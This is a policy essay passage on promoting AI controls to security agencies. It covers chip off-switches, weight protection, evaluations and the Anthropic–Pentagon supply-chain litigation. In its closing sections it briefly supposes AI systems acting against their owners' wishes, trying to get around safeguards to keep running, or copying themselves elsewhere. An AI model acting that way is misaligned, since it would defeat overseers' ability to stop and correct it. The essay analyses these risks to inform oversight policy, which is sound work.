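The strategy depends on officials being more willing to act for the sake of control and security than for safety. As evidence that they are, people usually cite two name changes first. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

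Only the British change clearly fits. The institute was to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and other crime, but it kept researching whether AI systems do what their developers intend. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for this research. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name but did not add "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so an advocate would not have won him over just by replacing one word with the other.

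The policies the Trump administration kept from its predecessor are a better test. President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, and his export controls kept the best chips from China. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, even though Biden had used a defence law to require the reports. Trump loosened the export controls at times but kept them, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. So the measure aimed at a rival outlasted the one aimed at safety. But another explanation is that the order put duties on American companies, while the controls mainly restricted foreigners.

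The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more encouraging for the strategy. Its cover line was "Winning the Race", and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes its insistence on security against China. But the plan also recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on how AI models reach their outputs, how people can keep control of them, and how well they withstand attack. Safety researchers had been asking for work on the first two for years. The administration's reason was that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. The plan didn't say how much money the programme should get, but DARPA had paid for related research before, in a programme on explaining AI decisions that began in 2017.

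The British government has gone further. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on other countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants those countries to agree on during Britain's presidency of the G20. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from bad actors.

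Most safety advocates would support all four. Burnham presented them in a speech that also mentioned a suspected AI-assisted attack on the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry and announced another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how it would divide the money, so the share for testing could be small. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute was meanwhile warning that existing safety methods had "significant limitations". The institute evidently still raised safety with the prime minister after its change of name.

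Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen eleven days earlier offers a sharper contrast, because Trump himself responded differently to two ways of describing the problem. He was apparently willing to accept human control of AI in the military while rejecting regulation in general. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Bessent added that this had "nothing to do with competition", although he also wanted American laboratories to keep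 their lead.

This is weak evidence that he would pay for anything. According to Voice of America, the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks, and a promise to involve a human doesn't commit anyone to building a safeguard. But the agreement does suggest that a president who dislikes AI regulation may consider a proposal about who gives the orders. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two leaders had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, so the word "safety" is not always an obstacle.

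### Advocates and their reasons

Several people have recommended some version of this strategy, usually with conditions. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, defended building restrictions into chips by pointing to arms control. In remarks that CNAS (2024) reprinted that January, he argued that "verification technologies were absolutely key to guaranteeing treaties" on nuclear weapons, citing the seismometers that detect underground tests. Seismometers are a different precedent from the locks, because they reassure a rival rather than restrain the owner's own side and its allies. But Fist was also betting that officials would accept an unfamiliar control on computing if it resembled one that had served national security.

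In December, CNAS (2024) urged American policymakers to speed up work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, for AI safety as well as governance. It warned that such features can be good or bad. It praised the security module in Apple's phones, which protects the owner, and criticised the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private data.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagined that the American government had taken over the development of AI that matches people at every mental task, mainly to build it before its adversaries. Many safety advocates dislike that aim. She took no position on whether the government should take over, but accepted that stopping autocratic states from dominating the world with AI would be essential. To keep such a project from causing a disaster, she proposed thresholds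 at which development must stop, a board with the legal power to refuse approval for new models, and a team to work on verifying international agreements.

Her argument for caution was that a careless project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo". She also drew some of her proposals from the security agencies' own practices. To get warnings about dangerous AI capabilities to top officials quickly, she proposed adapting CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials who already trust CRITIC don't need to be persuaded that urgent warnings should reach them quickly.

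Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more worried about the agencies themselves. In *Locked Down*, he warns that trusting them blindly would put advanced AI in the hands of intelligence services or capricious political appointees. He still defends treating AI as a security matter, because it has "actual national security risks" that officials are right to take seriously. His condition is that the resulting measures spread power between civilian and intelligence agencies, between Congress and the president, and between government and outsiders.

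### Why the motive need not matter

None of these writers claims outright that an official's motive is irrelevant. The argument for that has three premises:

1. Officials will pay for measures that give them control.
2. Some of those measures also make accidents less likely.
3. What a measure does depends on how it works and how people use it, whatever the reason for buying it.

If all three are true, advocates who want to prevent accidents can support such a measure even if officials support it for the control it gives them.

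The locks are good evidence for the first premise, because Kennedy's administration asked Congress to pay for them and made them a top national priority. The evidence from AI is weaker. It consists of a British budget that combines testing with cyber defence, an American research recommendation, and bills about smuggling. That is still more than advocates could expect from governments with no interest in the subject.

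The second premise was only partly true of nuclear weapons, because locks could block some stray currents but could do nothing about fires. It may be truer of AI. A warhead can't decide to launch itself, so engineers needed one kind of device against stray current and another against a disobedient officer. An AI system that can act on its own might take harmful steps that nobody ordered. To its developer this is an accident, but it resembles unauthorised use, because the system is using its access in ways its owners forbid. Limiting what a system can reach, recording what it does, and letting staff stop it quickly would help in this case, and also if a spy or a disgruntled employee were instructing the system. A security agency has good reasons to want all three measures.

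The lock's own history supports the third premise. Historians still disagree sixty years later about whether Kennedy meant to restrain allies, American officers or madmen, but whatever his aim, a pilot without the code couldn't arm a locked bomb. The device had already changed purpose before it reached Kennedy, when Agnew saw that Wilkes's safety switch could address the worry about custody. Similarly, a defence ministry's reasons for paying for a tool needn't limit what safety researchers can do with it.

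The time needed to develop these measures is another reason to offer them to security agencies. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own use would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, or late 2031 at the earliest if work had started when he published. If advocates wait until governments want such chips for safety, the chips may arrive too late to matter. A programme meant to enforce export controls would at least have begun the work earlier.

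Advocates can follow this strategy without hiding their reasons. Marvin Stern raised both accidents and the authority to launch in a single briefing to Acheson. O'Gara and colleagues likewise discuss export controls, theft and the loss of control over AI systems in one document that any official can read.

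## The case against, and a test for telling useful measures apart

The case for the strategy assumes the security agency and the safety advocate want to restrain the same people, which may not be true. An agency that pays for a means of control will decide whom to control. In 2026, the Pentagon decided that one of its own AI suppliers was a danger.

### Whoever holds the code

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

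In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake might do. He told Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave".

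The point about reliability concerned accidents, but the Pentagon treated the whole dispute as one about who was in charge. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two separate laws.

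In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael feared being disarmed by a private company, much as Lemnitzer had feared being disarmed by a code that arrived late.

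Two courts reviewed the label, one for each law, and reached opposite results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Nobody disputed that once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. An update meant a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. By then the government's lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and said instead that it might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them.

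On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law behind this label has a broader definition, which covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old model "trapped in amber". The majority therefore accepted that the company's influence over its models was a security risk. It also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

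Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, sides with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the majority turned a defence against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

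The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings stood. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A month later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

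The appeals ruling creates a problem for anyone who wants to promote safety measures as a form of control. Developers make models safer largely by shaping their behavior through training, and the majority counted the ability to do this as part of the risk. If the ruling survives, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain orders could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude that supplier.

In a memorandum of 5 June, quoted by Fudan University, Trump had already required contracts to ensure that no company could "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a national security system without the government's knowledge and approval. In the same memorandum, he asked for AI that is "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under these terms, an off-switch is welcome as long as the supplier can't use it without the government's knowledge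 and approval.

Supporters of the strategy can reply that this is how the locks worked too. They restrained people below the president on the president's behalf, and few people today would rather have left the decision to a colonel. It also isn't obvious that a company should decide how an elected government fights. Anthropic didn't claim that right. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that its lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't suit them. But this reply concedes that a tool the Pentagon buys will not restrain the Pentagon. Advocates who worry about the government's own use of AI therefore need a different sponsor, most plausibly in Congress, where the locks also had their first sponsor.

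### Foreign buyers notice

Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, has pointed out that a remote off-switch could put off even allied buyers of American chips. A bank or hospital in an allied country would have to trust every future American administration not to use it.

China objected before any such feature existed. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shut-down functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them. This may partly explain why Nvidia was more relaxed about location checks in private with Representative Foster than its trade association was in public.

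Friendly countries have already had access to American technology cut off, although it was AI models and not chips. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to IANS's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate.

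Indian developers lost access to the models overnight. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes the debate that followed, which included proposals for a $5 billion annual fund for Indian AI and calls to switch to open-source models. Nobody knows yet how many buyers will leave, but all this was a reaction to a single order. A permanent switch in every chip would give foreign governments a lasting reason to look for other suppliers.

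They also have more choice than NATO's members had. An ally that disliked the locks in 1962 could hardly buy its warheads from someone else. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, users move to smugglers, offshore providers and private copies that nobody monitors. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools.

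This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, which is also the main argument for tracking chips. It doesn't show that tracking would make evasion worse. Gomes in fact favours controls built into chips, arguing that they would make it safer to let the models circulate.

Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons as well as allied ones, possibly to avoid giving offence, whereas the Chip Security Act covers only exports. As a partial remedy, Congress could require the same feature in chips sold at home. American cloud companies would probably object as strongly as foreign ones, but a feature that Americans accepted for themselves would be easier to defend abroad.

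### Power in fewer hands

A president with the only code to a nuclear weapon gains very little power over his own citizens, since he can't use the weapon to watch or arrest them. AI could give him more, for example through mass surveillance of Americans, which was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that did the work of these people and obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. Improving a leader's control over AI would then make a disaster more likely, even if the systems never malfunctioned.

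Computing power is already concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips AI needs. An off-switch in American-designed chips would also give the United States a say over what everyone else may run.

At home, the appeals ruling supports the same conclusion. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The phrase comes from the losing party, but the June memorandum gives it some support. According to a law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum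 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy.

One reply is that governments don't need new technology for any of this, so a chip feature would add less to their power than it seems. Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off with an announcement and a contract clause, and Washington shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models with an export order. The reply is fair for location checks but less convincing for an off-switch, because export orders and contract clauses depend on a company that can refuse, delay or sue. Lin's ruling came about because Anthropic could do all three. If a government controlled the chips directly, the company could object only after the machines had stopped.

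The better reply is to divide control among several parties, which Leicht made a condition of treating AI as a security matter. Shared control of training runs would do this most thoroughly, but it is among the least developed hardware proposals. Most of the measures that agencies could buy soon give control to a single owner.

### Accidents, and what control makes acceptable

The locks did little about fires and crashes, and the promise of them helped to get more warheads sent to more places. Critics of the June memorandum fear that a promise of control will similarly lead to wider use of AI. In it, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, with "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models, and also asked for control over them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum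 pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks that the memorandum and an executive order of the same week mark a more cautious policy than Trump's earlier one, although both documents aim at faster adoption. Both EPIC and Klare could be right, since officials may adopt AI more quickly because they feel they have it under control.

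Suppose, for illustration, that each AI system in service carries one unit of risk from accidents and one from deliberate misuse. A control measure that removes 80% of the misuse risk and none of the accident risk lowers the risk per system from 2 units to 1.2. If the agency then uses more than about 1.7 times as many systems (2 ÷ 1.2), the total risk is higher than before. If the measure also prevented accidents, the agency could add many more systems before the total risk exceeded its original level.

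The Anthropic dispute illustrates the other half of the objection, because an argument about control pushed aside an argument about accidents. Amodei had raised the factual question of whether Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, but neither ruling depended on the answer. The judges had to decide whether a supplier's restrictions made it a security risk, and meanwhile the Pentagon moved its classified work elsewhere. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the new models may well come with fewer limits.

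It is hard to know how much of the faster adoption is due to controls. The armed forces wanted more AI anyway, just as they had wanted more warheads before anyone promised locks. If they will adopt the systems either way, the systems are better with controls than without. Safety researchers can also hold officials to the word "robust" in the memorandum.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

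A code lock controls who can use a warhead, which has no aims of its own. Once an authorised person enters the code, the lock has done its job. An AI system's most worrying failures may come after an authorised person has given it an order. Lin's order records as undisputed that models like Claude can act in ways that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. A code cannot prevent a system from carrying out a good order badly. Unlike a loose wire in a warhead, a sufficiently capable system might also try to get around a safeguard to keep itself running.

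A thief also cannot copy a warhead, only take it, and the custodians can discover the loss by counting what remains. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file, so a thief can copy them while the owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. Nobody can then control how the thief uses the copy, unless the chips it runs on enforce some limit. The developer's safety training offers little protection, since researchers undid such training for less than 20 cents in an experiment Gomes cites.

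Chips are more like warheads, because inspectors can count them. But a chip will run whatever its owner gives it, and small models run on ordinary computers. In January 2025, despite American restrictions on chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said rivalled the leading American ones.

The makers also differ. The government's own laboratories designed the warheads, while private companies make the leading AI models and replace them every few months. Kennedy's advisers had to worry about allies, officers and madmen, but nobody suspected Sandia of planning to withhold the warheads. With AI, Hegseth worried about the manufacturer as well.

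### Four measures tested

Three questions help separate measures that would make AI safer from those that would mainly shift power. Which hazard does the measure reduce? Who can use it to stop someone else? And what will people feel free to do once they have it?

| Measure | Hazard it reduces | Who holds the key | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip off-switches | Use of chips by smugglers or by parties who break an agreement | Whoever issues the licences, probably Washington | Sales to less trusted buyers, and pressure on all buyers |
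| Location checks | Smuggling | Nobody, since the checks only report | Looser export controls on countries that smugglers pass through |
| Protection of model weights | Theft, and perhaps a system copying itself elsewhere | The developer | Work on more dangerous models, with fewer outsiders able to examine them |
| Evaluation for unintended behaviour | Accidents, including harmful acts that nobody ordered | Whoever can block a model that fails | Wider use of models that pass |

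An off-switch does worst on the second question. It would help with an accident only if someone noticed in time and knew which chips to stop. The switch would take up little of the chip. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security circuits on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Each circuit would let the chip work only while it had an unused allowance from the licence-holder. But nobody has built a working prototype, and buyers would have good reason to fear whoever granted the allowances. Advocates should support this only with a divided key, and probably only as part of an agreement signed by the buyers' governments.

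Location checks are less dangerous because they can't stop anything. They also don't directly prevent accidents, and their value for safety depends on a future agreement to limit AI. Ansari argues that equipment for checking such an agreement doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves a trace that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Location checks offer a modest benefit with modest drawbacks, and officials already want them.

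Security agencies also need little persuading to protect model weights. Trump's June memorandum tells them to guard the leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Guarding weights mainly helps against theft, which is unauthorised use. It also gives some protection against accidents, because an AI system that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would meet the same barriers as a spy. The drawback is that a developer could cite security to keep out independent researchers, so advocates should ask for guaranteed access for outside testers in the same package. These protections don't help with models whose developers have already published the weights.

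Only evaluation is aimed directly at accidents. It resembles Peurifoy's safety devices, but it already has customers. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, by giving it tasks that imitate real work and comparing its behaviour with a standard. An official who fears that a supplier has tampered with a model needs much the same test as a researcher who fears that its training went wrong, since both are looking for behaviour that nobody has told them about. Lin noted that the government never explained why its own testing would fail to find hidden biases. Better tests could have addressed part of Michael's worry without excluding anyone.

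Evaluation has two weaknesses. First, an agency that tests its own purchases can set the pass mark as low as it likes and keep the results secret, so somebody outside the agency needs the power to see them. Second, a pass may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model fails none of 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries, provided the trials resemble real use. To reach the one-in-a-million standard Walske set for warheads in accidents, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. Sandia handled a similar problem by making weapons fail in a chosen way, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably for an AI model.
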